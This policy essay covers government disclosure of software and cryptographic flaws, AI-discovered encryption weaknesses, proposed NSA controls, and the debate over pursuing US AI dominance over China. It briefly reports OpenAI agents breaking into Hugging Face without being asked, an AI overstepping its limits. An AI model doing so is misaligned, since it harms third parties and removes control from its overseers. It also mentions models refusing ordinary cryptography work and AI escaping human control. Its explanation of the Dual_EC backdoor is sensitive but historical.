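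Board members ask how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether owners would install a patch. They weigh the answers against what spies or police could learn by using the flaw, and whether there is another way to learn it. They also consider the harm to American companies and to relations with allies if people found out that the government had known about the flaw. But the charter has a large exception. If the government got a flaw from a foreign partner or a private seller under a secrecy agreement, the board may never get to decide on it.

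Little is known about how many flaws the government discloses and how many it keeps. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. It did not say how long it had used them before disclosing them, and the remaining 9% could include the most dangerous. According to the first official count, released in early 2025 after pressure from Senator Ron Wyden, the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of which had first come up for review in earlier years. The number it kept is still secret, so nobody outside the government can calculate the share it disclosed.

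The process may also be too slow for the number of flaws now being found. Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that it must change because AI is driving a surge in vulnerabilities. Ten agencies can discuss a few dozen flaws a year one at a time, but Anthropic's models alone had found nearly 38,000 possible flaws by November.

### Secret mathematics in the 1970s

In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, wrote a secret paper showing that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks worked out a practical method in 1973, essentially the one now called RSA. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a public channel. GCHQ made little use of these discoveries and told only its American partners about them.

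Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published Williamson's method in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ made the earlier British work public in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. The secrecy denied the three Britons credit and may have delayed public-key cryptography by a few years, with no obvious gain for British intelligence. Outsiders found the idea within two to four years, without machines that could do mathematics for them and, as far as anyone knows, without a leak or a hint.

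The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a more mixed case. IBM designed this cipher in the early 1970s, the NSA helped evaluate it, and the US government adopted it in 1977. DES scrambles data partly by looking up values in fixed tables. The designers had changed the tables during development without explaining why, so many academics suspected the NSA of hiding a back door in them.

Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published *differential cryptanalysis*, an attack in which the codebreaker encrypts many pairs of messages with small, chosen differences and studies how the differences spread. It broke several ciphers but worked surprisingly badly against DES. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design of DES, explained in 1994 that IBM had known of the attack by 1974 and had chosen the cipher's tables to resist it. IBM had kept quiet after talking to the NSA,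 which didn't want to reveal the method.

Banks and other users were therefore safe from an attack that the public didn't know existed for more than fifteen years. But the key was only 56 bits long. According to the NSA's internal history, the agency had wanted 48 bits and IBM 64. The NSA had blocked an attack that anyone who discovered it could use, but accepted a key short enough to be found by trying every possibility, given a great deal of computing power. In 1977 mainly the NSA had that much. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that could try every 56-bit key in about nine days. The same machine would have needed more than six years for a 64-bit key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try.

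### A lock with a spare key

Dual_EC_DRBG was a generator of random numbers, which computers need to make secret keys. NIST published it as a standard in 2006, and the NSA had promoted it. The generator starts from a secret number *s* and two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. The point *sQ* becomes the output, which outsiders may see, and *sP* supplies the next secret number. Ordinarily nobody can get from one to the other. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Multiplying the output by *d* gives

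*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

which is the generator's next secret and lets that person predict everything it produces afterwards.

On the small curve used earlier to explain encryption, with *P* = (5, 1) and *Q* = (0, 6), *d* is 11. If *s* is 3, the output is 3*Q* = (6, 3). Multiplying that point by 11 gives (10, 6), which equals 3*P*. The real generator drops 16 bits of each output, so an eavesdropper has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

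Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out in August 2007, within about a year of the standard's publication, that such a *d* could exist. The standard stayed in place for another six years. In September 2013 newspapers reported, from Snowden's documents, that the NSA had deliberately shaped it. As Castro (2026) recalls in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, NIST then withdrew the standard, and the affair damaged confidence in the government's role in setting standards.

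NSA officials call a weakness that only they can exploit "nobody but us". Dual_EC seemed to be one, because calculating *d* from *P* and *Q* means solving the hard elliptic-curve problem. The equipment maker Juniper used the generator in its firewalls, with its own choice of *Q*. In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's code and replaced *Q* with another point, presumably one for which they knew *d*, so they didn't need the NSA's *d*. Juniper didn't notice until December 2015. Until then the intruders could probably read the private traffic of many of its customers, who included US government agencies. If the generator had still been in use in 2026, a weakness in 256-bit curves might have let others calculate *d* as well.

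### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. The NSA used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw, according to the *Washington Post*, and former officials called the intelligence it brought in extraordinary. The agency apparently told Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen the exploit. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit one month later. On 12 May, hackers whom the United States and Britain later linked to North Korea released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread. It locked files and demanded a ransom.

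WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries within days. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts, and the National Audit Office estimated that the health service had cancelled about 19,000 appointments. In June another program built on the same exploit, NotPetya, caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion. The United States blamed Russia for NotPetya.

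A patch had existed for 59 days before WannaCry, and the NSA's defenders can rightly say that hospitals should have installed it. But hospitals are slow to install patches, and the review board is supposed to take that into account. If Microsoft had learned of the flaw in 2012, owners would have had about five years to patch their computers.

The security company Symantec found in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using a version of another NSA tool since March 2016, before the leak, along with an exploit for a related Windows flaw. Symantec thought the group had probably copied what it saw when the NSA attacked. An agency that uses a flaw often enough may therefore show its targets how to use it.

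### How long does a flaw stay exclusive?

Theft and copying are hard to predict, but researchers have tried to measure rediscovery, in which somebody else finds the same flaw. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, studied a private collection of just over 200 zero-day exploits, made between 2002 and 2016, to see how many of the underlying flaws had become public. In a typical year, others found about 5.7% of the flaws, and the average flaw lasted 6.9 years before becoming public.

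Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a much higher figure in the same year. They used public records of more than 4,000 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android, and OpenSSL, and counted how often two people reported the same flaw. They estimated that 15 to 20% of flaws have at least two independent discoverers within a year. In Android, about a fifth had a second discoverer within 90 days.

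The estimates differ mostly because the studies examined different kinds of flaws. RAND's collection belonged to professionals who wanted flaws that would last and had turned each one into a working exploit. Herr and his colleagues looked at heavily studied programs whose makers often pay for reports of flaws, so many people were searching the same code, often with the same tools. RAND also missed any rediscovery that stayed private, such as one by a Russian intelligence service, so its figure is probably too low. The flaws an agency would most like to keep may well resemble RAND's, but a flaw in Chrome or Android that an ordinary researcher could find is more like the ones Herr and his colleagues studied.

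If the yearly rate *r* stays constant, the chance that a flaw remains exclusive for three years is (1 − *r*)³. The table also gives the chance that ten such flaws all remain exclusive, assuming they are independent, and the chance for a single flaw if AI tripled the rate. The tripling is only an illustration.

| Yearly rate | One flaw, three years | All ten flaws, three years | One flaw, if AI triples the rate |
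|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 84% | 17% | 57% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 61% | 0.8% | 17% |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 51% | 0.1% | 6% |

Even at RAND's rate, an agency with ten secret flaws should expect to have lost at least one after three years, usually without knowing which.

The constant rate is a simplification. RAND found that about 40% of flaws overlapped over the full 14 years, whereas a steady 5.7% a year would give 56%. Presumably people find the easy flaws early and the hard ones take longer. AI will probably change this pattern as well as the average rate. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing how fast people find flaws and which kinds they find. Searching now takes little effort, and similar models are likely to search in similar places.

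If only the best model can find a flaw, knowledge of the flaw stays exclusive for about as long as the AI lead lasts, as with the cryptographic discoveries. An annual review would often come too late. The board could decide in January to keep a flaw for good reasons, and by September a Chinese company could have released a model that can find it.

### What officials did with the 2026 discoveries

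On the public evidence, the government mostly chose to repair the weaknesses when Anthropic and OpenAI reported their cryptographic discoveries. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been talking privately with the administration since the summer, and that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even they expected. Anthropic reportedly knew of the elliptic-curve weakness by October, so at least a month passed between the discovery and the warning of 2 December. That delay seems reasonable for a problem of this size.

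The NSA also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). This is weak evidence against the theory that the NSA has known about the weakness since 2015, since Whitehouse might not know what the NSA knew then.

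A spy agency loses less when weak encryption is repaired than when a flaw in Windows is. When Microsoft patches a flaw, the NSA loses access through it to every computer that installs the patch. If a foreign ministry replaces a weak elliptic curve, the NSA can no longer read the ministry's new messages, but it can still try to decrypt old ones it has recorded. It can therefore warn everyone about the weakness and still benefit from it. No public evidence shows that the NSA is doing this, but the value of those old messages would be a strong reason to keep its method of breaking the curve secret even after most owners have replaced it.

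It is less clear who made the decision. Anthropic and OpenAI described "close consultation on what to disclose and when" with the government, but their statement didn't mention the equities process. According to VandeHei, the companies shared their progress with the NSA and CAISI. If the review board wasn't involved, the Treasury and the Energy Department may have had no vote on how much to tell the banking and power industries.

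Foreigners have a further reason for doubt. The Chinese state newspaper 科技日报 (*Science and Technology Daily*), in *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), asked whether the companies would have published promptly without the earlier leaks. It also asked how to keep AI from becoming some countries' secret weapon for reading others' codes. Chinese officials are poorly placed to complain, because since September 2021 China has required makers of digital products to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and Microsoft suspects that Chinese intelligence services benefit. But foreign organizations with no part in that policy, such as a bank in Brazil, could ask the same questions.

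### Should the NSA control this research?

The NSA is considering rules that would give it much more control over future discoveries. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, cites two unnamed people who described three proposals. Staff doing sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies would need government security clearances, commercial users would get less help from AI in finding weaknesses, and the NSA would see any important finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The same people said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, though VandeHei was unsure whether every laboratory had complied.

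The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was working with the companies to protect them from foreign spies who are "actively targeting" their technology and people, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The reply, as reported there, does not contradict the account of a pause or of the proposed clearances. Both sides could be right, because an agency can protect a company from spies and also ask it to stop one line of research.

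There is a good case for secrecy. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to break encryption. If fewer people know a method, a spy has fewer people to recruit. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that who sees such work, and when, is the kind of decision the government "correctly has decided they get to make". Even temporary secrecy can be useful. GCHQ's methods stayed exclusive for at least two years, and even one year of secrecy now could give many owners time to switch to a stronger curve.

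But this argument supports only hiding a known method of attack, and the proposals go further. A pause in research also delays the discovery of the next weakness. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If both figures are right and Chinese researchers kept working, the pause used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this field. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The GCHQ case supports his claim over several years, but not over several months.

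Limits on ordinary users also have drawbacks. On 8 December Anthropic banned customers from using Claude to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. The company, quoted by the cryptographer Grubbs (2026) in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, expects the ban to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models but admits that it may block some work on designing new cryptography. The affected sessions could still be a large share of those that cryptographers need. Grubbs reports that models have refused to help colleagues with ordinary academic work that they would have helped with weeks earlier. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions, while small firms and independent researchers go without.

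He also worries that the NSA will gain the control over academic cryptography that it has sought for half a century. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has proposed going further, perhaps by reserving the most dangerous abilities, including breaking encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories. The owners of hospitals and banks would then depend entirely on the NSA to decide what to tell them. The agency would see each weakness first and could also use it for spying.

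### Review by outsiders

Outside cryptographers can check that judgement, and they have caught official mistakes before. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which the government would have held spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in its safeguards, as Castro recounts, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. Outsiders suspected for years that the tables in DES hid a back door, although the NSA had helped make the tables stronger. A few trusted reviewers could have told the public this without explaining the attack.

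The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which assessed Anthropic's lattice papers, could play this part. Its 21 listed members serve in a personal capacity and advise on how to disclose a break, inform those affected and prepare for the next one. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the group but has stressed that it isn't an Anthropic group. When CIRG appeared in late November, its website did not explain how it chooses incidents or whether it has any formal authority, according to *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026). So far, the group depends on what the laboratories choose to show it.

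The lattice assessment went well, and CIRG also used it to welcome research of this kind by AI laboratories, provided they disclose the results responsibly. But that was an easier case, because the attack was too impractical for its publication to put anyone at risk. The assessment doesn't cover the elliptic-curve weakness, where owners most need independent advice and a leak would do the most harm.

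Showing a dangerous method to more people always adds some risk. But laboratories could give it to three or four reviewers who promise to keep it secret, and let them publish only which systems are affected, how urgent the repair is, and a date for reconsidering what remains secret. For findings made by AI, that date should be a few months away rather than a year. The proposed clearances could make even this difficult, because the government normally gives them only to American citizens, and at least five of CIRG's members work at institutions in Switzerland, Germany, France and Singapore. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might even lose access to their own work once the government classified it.

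## The case for dominance: denying a rival a first and lasting advantage

People who want American AI dominance are usually thinking about more than patches and encryption keys. They expect much more capable AI soon, and they believe that whichever country has it will be able to give orders to the others. For them, a lead too short to replace a hospital's encryption might still be long enough to settle who holds that power. The strongest form of their argument has four premises:

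1. Advanced AI will give a state large military, intelligence and economic power.
2. Some state will obtain it first.
3. A rival that obtained it first would use it to coerce others.
4. A lead can be kept or widened, because AI speeds up AI research.

Therefore a state should aim to be first and stay ahead.

"Stay ahead" can mean that the United States must not fall behind or, more strongly, that it must gain a *decisive strategic advantage*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines this as enough superiority for one actor to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically. A state with that advantage could, for example, order every other country to stop its AI programme and enforce the order.

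Some officials speak only of staying ahead. *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI, and that two days later Senator Jim Banks said the country must not lose the race. Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance goes further, because a country can be ahead and still have challengers. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, also wants more than a narrow lead. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, its analyst Mahmood (2026) proposes to "maintain and widen our lead", deny adversaries advanced AI, and prepare to "potentially disable" dangerous foreign projects.

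The best-known statement of the strong case for dominance is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that those who have superintelligence will wield "complete dominance over those who don't".

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is somewhere in between. In January 2025 he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that if China could not get millions of chips, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" for the United States and its allies. He called this a possibility. Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, proposes to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese firms from copying American models. Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors stayed that far behind, which is a reason to check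 its argument with some care.

Amodei also gives a reason to think the modest version isn't enough. Even if the United States and China had equally good AI, he expects that China could put more of its talent and money into military uses, and it has a large industrial base to build the weapons. If he is right, equally good AI would leave the United States weaker overall, so it would need a lead in AI just to keep the balance.

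### How much power would AI give?

Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. An American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI might produce a century of military progress in less than a decade.

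The arithmetic roughly works for leads of two or three years. If military technology advanced ten times as fast as it used to, such a lead would equal 20 to 30 years of progress at the old pace. But a nine-month lead would equal only seven and a half years, much less than the time between two generations of fighter aircraft. For nine months to equal 20 years, military progress would have to be about 27 times as fast as before. Aschenbrenner nevertheless calls it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". His claim depends on AI going from roughly human ability to far beyond it within those months.

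In June 2026 Amodei made a more extreme comparison, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Those forces are some five centuries apart, so he presumably meant the comparison as an illustration rather than an estimate.

In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, objects that a good model doesn't produce drones by itself, because somebody has to get the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment to where the fighting is. This is a good objection to claims about drones and missiles, especially since China is ahead in industrial robots. It is much weaker for espionage and hacking, because a spy agency can use a new hacking tool on the day it works. Mythos Preview's zero-days and the weakness in elliptic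 curves suggest that AI already gives a leader considerable intelligence power.

China's nuclear weapons are the biggest difficulty for the strong version. As long as some of them would survive an American first strike, a president could not simply overrule Beijing. Aschenbrenner answers that better sensors could locate even the quietest submarines, while millions of tiny drones sabotaged the missiles on land. But a country would have to build those sensors, spread them across an ocean and be almost certain it had found every submarine, because a single missed submarine could destroy several cities. It is hard to see how it could do all this in nine months, however capable its AI. A decisive advantage over another nuclear power therefore seems unlikely unless the lead becomes much longer than it is now.

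### Who would have it, and who would control it?

Companies have so far obtained advanced AI before states, which counts against the claim that some state will obtain it first. The US government learned of this year's cryptographic weaknesses because Anthropic and OpenAI reported them. Supporters of dominance can reply that a government can take control when it wants to, as in June, when US export controls forced Anthropic to switch off its two best models.

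There may also be no single moment when advanced AI arrives. Anthropic warns in *2028* that the word "race" can give the false impression of a finish line. If AI improves steadily, the leader reaches each level of ability first and the follower reaches it some months later. Being first then matters only if the leader can do something in those months that the follower cannot undo.

According to Amadori and colleagues, a central belief in the case for dominance is that whoever builds the AI will also be able to control it. People who expect superintelligence to escape human control see little value in winning, since the winner would lose control too. Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's position, because Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but assumes, when he writes about China, that it will remain a tool that governments control.

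In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to attack that company. Amodei (2026) cites the incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, as one of two reasons to slow down. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, urges the "Free World" to win the race but accepts that the winner would still face existential risks.

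The standard reply is that a country with a lead can use part of that lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner imagines a six-month delay at a critical point to make sure a system is safe. He argues that a country would have time for this if it were two years ahead, but not if it were two months ahead. In Bauschard's summary, Amodei similarly wants democracies to slow down by no more than their lead.

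A long lead is attractive even to people who care mostly about safety, because it would give developers time to work on it, but the present lead is too short. Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" of work on safety could greatly reduce the risks. If the United States used its whole lead of six to nine months for this work, it would still fall short of what he wants and would have no lead left. Getting the extra time would therefore require either a much longer lead or an agreement with China.

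### Would a rival use it to coerce others?

Much of Anthropic's case concerns how the Communist Party treats people inside China, including its use of facial recognition and other surveillance in Xinjiang. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country, and that readers should ask instead whether China is aggressive towards other countries.

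There is some evidence that China would use a large lead in AI to coerce other countries. The Volt Typhoon break-ins at American utilities looked like preparation for a conflict, and Beijing has never ruled out taking Taiwan by force. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare-earth minerals, which gave it leverage in a trade dispute with Washington. On the other hand, China has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. The United States also uses its technological advantages to put pressure on others, most obviously through its controls on chip exports. Chinese coercion is therefore plausible, but partly because powerful states generally do such things.

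Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what the Chinese leadership intends. He argues from what China could do, as defence planners usually do, because a government can change its intentions faster than its rivals can catch up in technology. Chinese planners can reason the same way about the United States, and much of the case against dominance starts from that point.

He has a better argument about permanence. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could join a coup or refuse to shoot. A ruler with robot police would not have that problem, so his regime, and any dominance it gained over other countries, might last indefinitely. A small chance of something irreversible can justify a lot of precaution. But the danger extends beyond China. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that democratic governments could misuse AI in the same way, and he wants to ban them from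 using fully autonomous weapons at home.

### Does a lead grow by itself?

A better AI model can write code and run experiments for the next model, whereas a better tank doesn't help engineers much in designing the next tank. If AI speeds up its own development enough, the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest, and its lead keeps growing. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI builds its own successor without human help.

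A simple calculation shows what has to be true for the lead to grow. Take the longest software task that a model can reliably complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this length used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. Suppose the leader's models can do 16-hour tasks, and the follower is nine months behind at the old pace. The follower's models can then do tasks of

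16 / 2^(9/7) ≈ 6.6 hours.

Now the leader speeds up to a doubling every four months. After a year, it reaches 16 × 2³ = 128 hours. The follower's position depends on whether and when it speeds up too.

| What the follower does | Its task length after a year | Time it still needs to reach 128 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the old pace | 22 hours | 18 months |
| Speeds up once its own models can do 16-hour tasks | 27 hours | 9 months |
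| Speeds up at the same moment as the leader | 53 hours | 5 months |
| Copies the leader and stays three months behind | 76 hours | 3 months |

If the follower speeds up only when its own AI is good enough, both countries take the same path, nine months apart. The lead in time stays the same, but the gap in task length grows from about 9 hours to about 101. The lead in time grows only if the follower is stuck at the old pace. Supporters of dominance can fairly say that each month of lead is worth more when progress is faster, but a water company gets nothing extra because it still has nine months to install its patches.

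Copying is a problem for the America First Policy Institute in particular. Mahmood writes that open-weight models catch up with the frontier in three months on average, a little faster than Epoch AI's estimate of four, and that neither AI companies nor the government can limit their use. If he is right, chip controls can keep China from training the best models, but they can't keep an ability from adversaries for more than a few months after somebody releases it in an open model.

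### What AI already does for AI research

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's programs. Its engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they could without AI. Anthropic expects that the real gain was somewhat smaller.

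The company also tests each new model by having it speed up the same small AI training program as much as possible. In May 2025 its best model made the program three times as fast. In April 2026 Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Models are less good at deciding what to try. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Mythos Preview what it would have done next. A second model, which was given the outcome of the work, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. That result is less impressive because the moments were selected for poor human choices. People at Anthropic still choose which problems to work on.

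Research seems to have sped up further since then. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows the industry closely, discussed a chart showing that AI spending per researcher, apparently at OpenAI, had roughly quadrupled between July and late August. His best guess was that staff had got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a laboratory that builds a better model can use it for research well before its rivals can buy it, though spending doesn't measure results.

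There seems to be no comparable public data on how much Chinese laboratories have sped up. They can use their own models and, through resellers, American ones. Chips may hold them back more than software does, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Anthropic therefore expects more computing power to bring better methods and eventually a durable lead. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

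The leader can also run short of resources. Clancy and Naugle (2026) include chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers in *AI Sovereignty*, their model of how countries build up AI as a form of national power. They expect rapid growth to level off when any of these becomes scarce, and electricity might well be the first to run short in the United States. Their model is qualitative, so it can't predict when this would happen.

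The best evidence is the size of the lead, which has risen and fallen since 2023 without lasting growth, reaching fourteen months at most. This looks most like two countries on the same path some months apart, with copying sometimes bringing them closer, and not yet like a lead that grows by itself. However, if AI-assisted research only took off this summer, as Amodei says, a widening gap would barely show by now. If Chinese models are more than fourteen months behind at the end of 2027, his view will look much stronger.

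### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence with the atomic bomb, and the United States once had the kind of lead in nuclear weapons that he wants it to have in AI. It tested the first bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949.

The monopoly did achieve some things. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped end the war with Japan, although historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. The monopoly may also have discouraged Stalin from sending his much larger army into Western Europe, but nobody can show that he would have sent it otherwise.

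The American nuclear monopoly did not make the Soviet Union obey. Stalin kept control of Eastern Europe, and communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, Soviet forces cut the roads and railways to West Berlin. President Truman moved B-29 bombers to Britain as a signal, but the blockade lasted almost eleven months, and the city survived because cargo planes supplied it.

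The American monopoly also didn't stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to give up its weapons once an international authority controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections first, while the Americans kept their bombs. It refused and continued its own programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten war to force Moscow to accept international control, but Truman never tried this. He had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and using them would have meant killing huge numbers of people in a country that had been an ally in 1945.

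American officials also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, spoke of it lasting up to 20 years. In 1949 the CIA still considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had given Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it.

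The United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to build weapons, and Aschenbrenner thinks it could make a similar offer on AI once it has clearly won. But the main treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, dates from 1968, nineteen years after the American nuclear monopoly ended. Washington and Moscow worked out its main terms together because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. So the history supports bargaining between strong rivals more than dictating terms from a monopoly.

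Aschenbrenner could reply that Soviet leaders had no reason to give in because they knew they would soon have their own bomb. He would make his offer only when China could see that it had lost. AI also differs from the atomic bomb in that a powerful model can help design the next one, and a country can make as many copies of it as its chips allow, whereas Truman had few bombs. These differences could make an AI monopoly more useful than the nuclear one was. But for the offer to work, China would have to believe that it could never catch up, and a country six to nine months behind has little reason to believe that.

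### If only one side holds back

The best reply to most of these objections is that American restraint would not, by itself, limit China's choices. If the United States stopped improving its AI for two years and China continued at its present pace, China would catch up within six to nine months and be well over a year ahead by the end. If advanced AI is dangerous in the wrong hands, that danger would remain, and the United States would be less able to respond to it. Even Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

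Amodei relies on this reply when people ask him for a pause. In December he said he would support one only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China, as Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. But he doesn't think the reply rules out all restraint. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejected a halt because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and also asked for laws setting speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

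Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would fail because each side would have too much to gain by cheating. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few hundred more. With AI, he argues, a few months' lead could give a secret programme a decisive advantage. If such a lead isn't decisive, a cheater gains much less and a treaty has a better chance. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his 2024 forecasts, found him more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though this falls far short of verified limits on training.

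American restraint might also slow China more than the reply assumes. *America First*, an essay on Substack, suggests that if Chinese laboratories depend heavily on public American models, American companies could slow them by releasing new abilities more slowly. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from public American ones. Kimi K3 is weak at hacking, an area where public American models refuse many requests, which gives the idea some support. But Chinese companies also have talented researchers and their own methods, so slower releases would probably delay them without stopping them. Slower releases would also make American hospitals and software makers wait for better models.

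The terms of a US offer to slow down matter too. Amodei's September plan also asked Washington to keep powerful chips from China, and China's commerce ministry dismissed it, a response Stan (2026) summed up in the headline *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. To Beijing, an offer to slow down together while one side keeps the chips may look much like a plan for American dominance.

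The reply is therefore a strong argument against stopping unilaterally but a much weaker one for trying to get two years ahead, because a country can avoid falling behind without seeking a permanent lead.

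## The case against dominance: how racing can reduce security

Trying to get two years ahead of China in AI could leave the United States less safe even if it succeeds, because of how China might respond. American officials may want a long lead only so that nobody can threaten their country, but Chinese officials can't be sure of that. They see a foreign government cutting off their supply of chips and building tools that could break into networks all over China, and they may respond by stealing more technology, testing their own systems less or preparing attacks in advance.

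### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He used the term *security dilemma* to mean that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. People protecting their homes rarely face this dilemma, because putting bars on a window doesn't endanger the neighbors. But Britain faced it before the First World War. It needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, and any such navy could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a fleet, the British believed it was aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right, but that they often overlooked the threat their own navy posed to Germany.

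He also quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three outcomes: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both do. He concluded that Britain should build, but never mentioned the fourth possibility, that neither country builds and both save the money.

The severity of the dilemma depends on two variables: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether a rival can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If a dollar of defence cancels more than a dollar of attack, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the competition dies down. If attack has the advantage, a side may gain by striking first. The second variable matters because recognisably defensive preparations are less threatening. A fort, for example, can't be used to invade, so a neighbour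 has little reason to fear it. Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can't tell attack from defence | Arms races, and a temptation to strike first | Some mutual fear, but both sides can usually be fairly safe |
| Rivals can tell them apart | States can arm without alarming each other, but aggression can still succeed | Safest |

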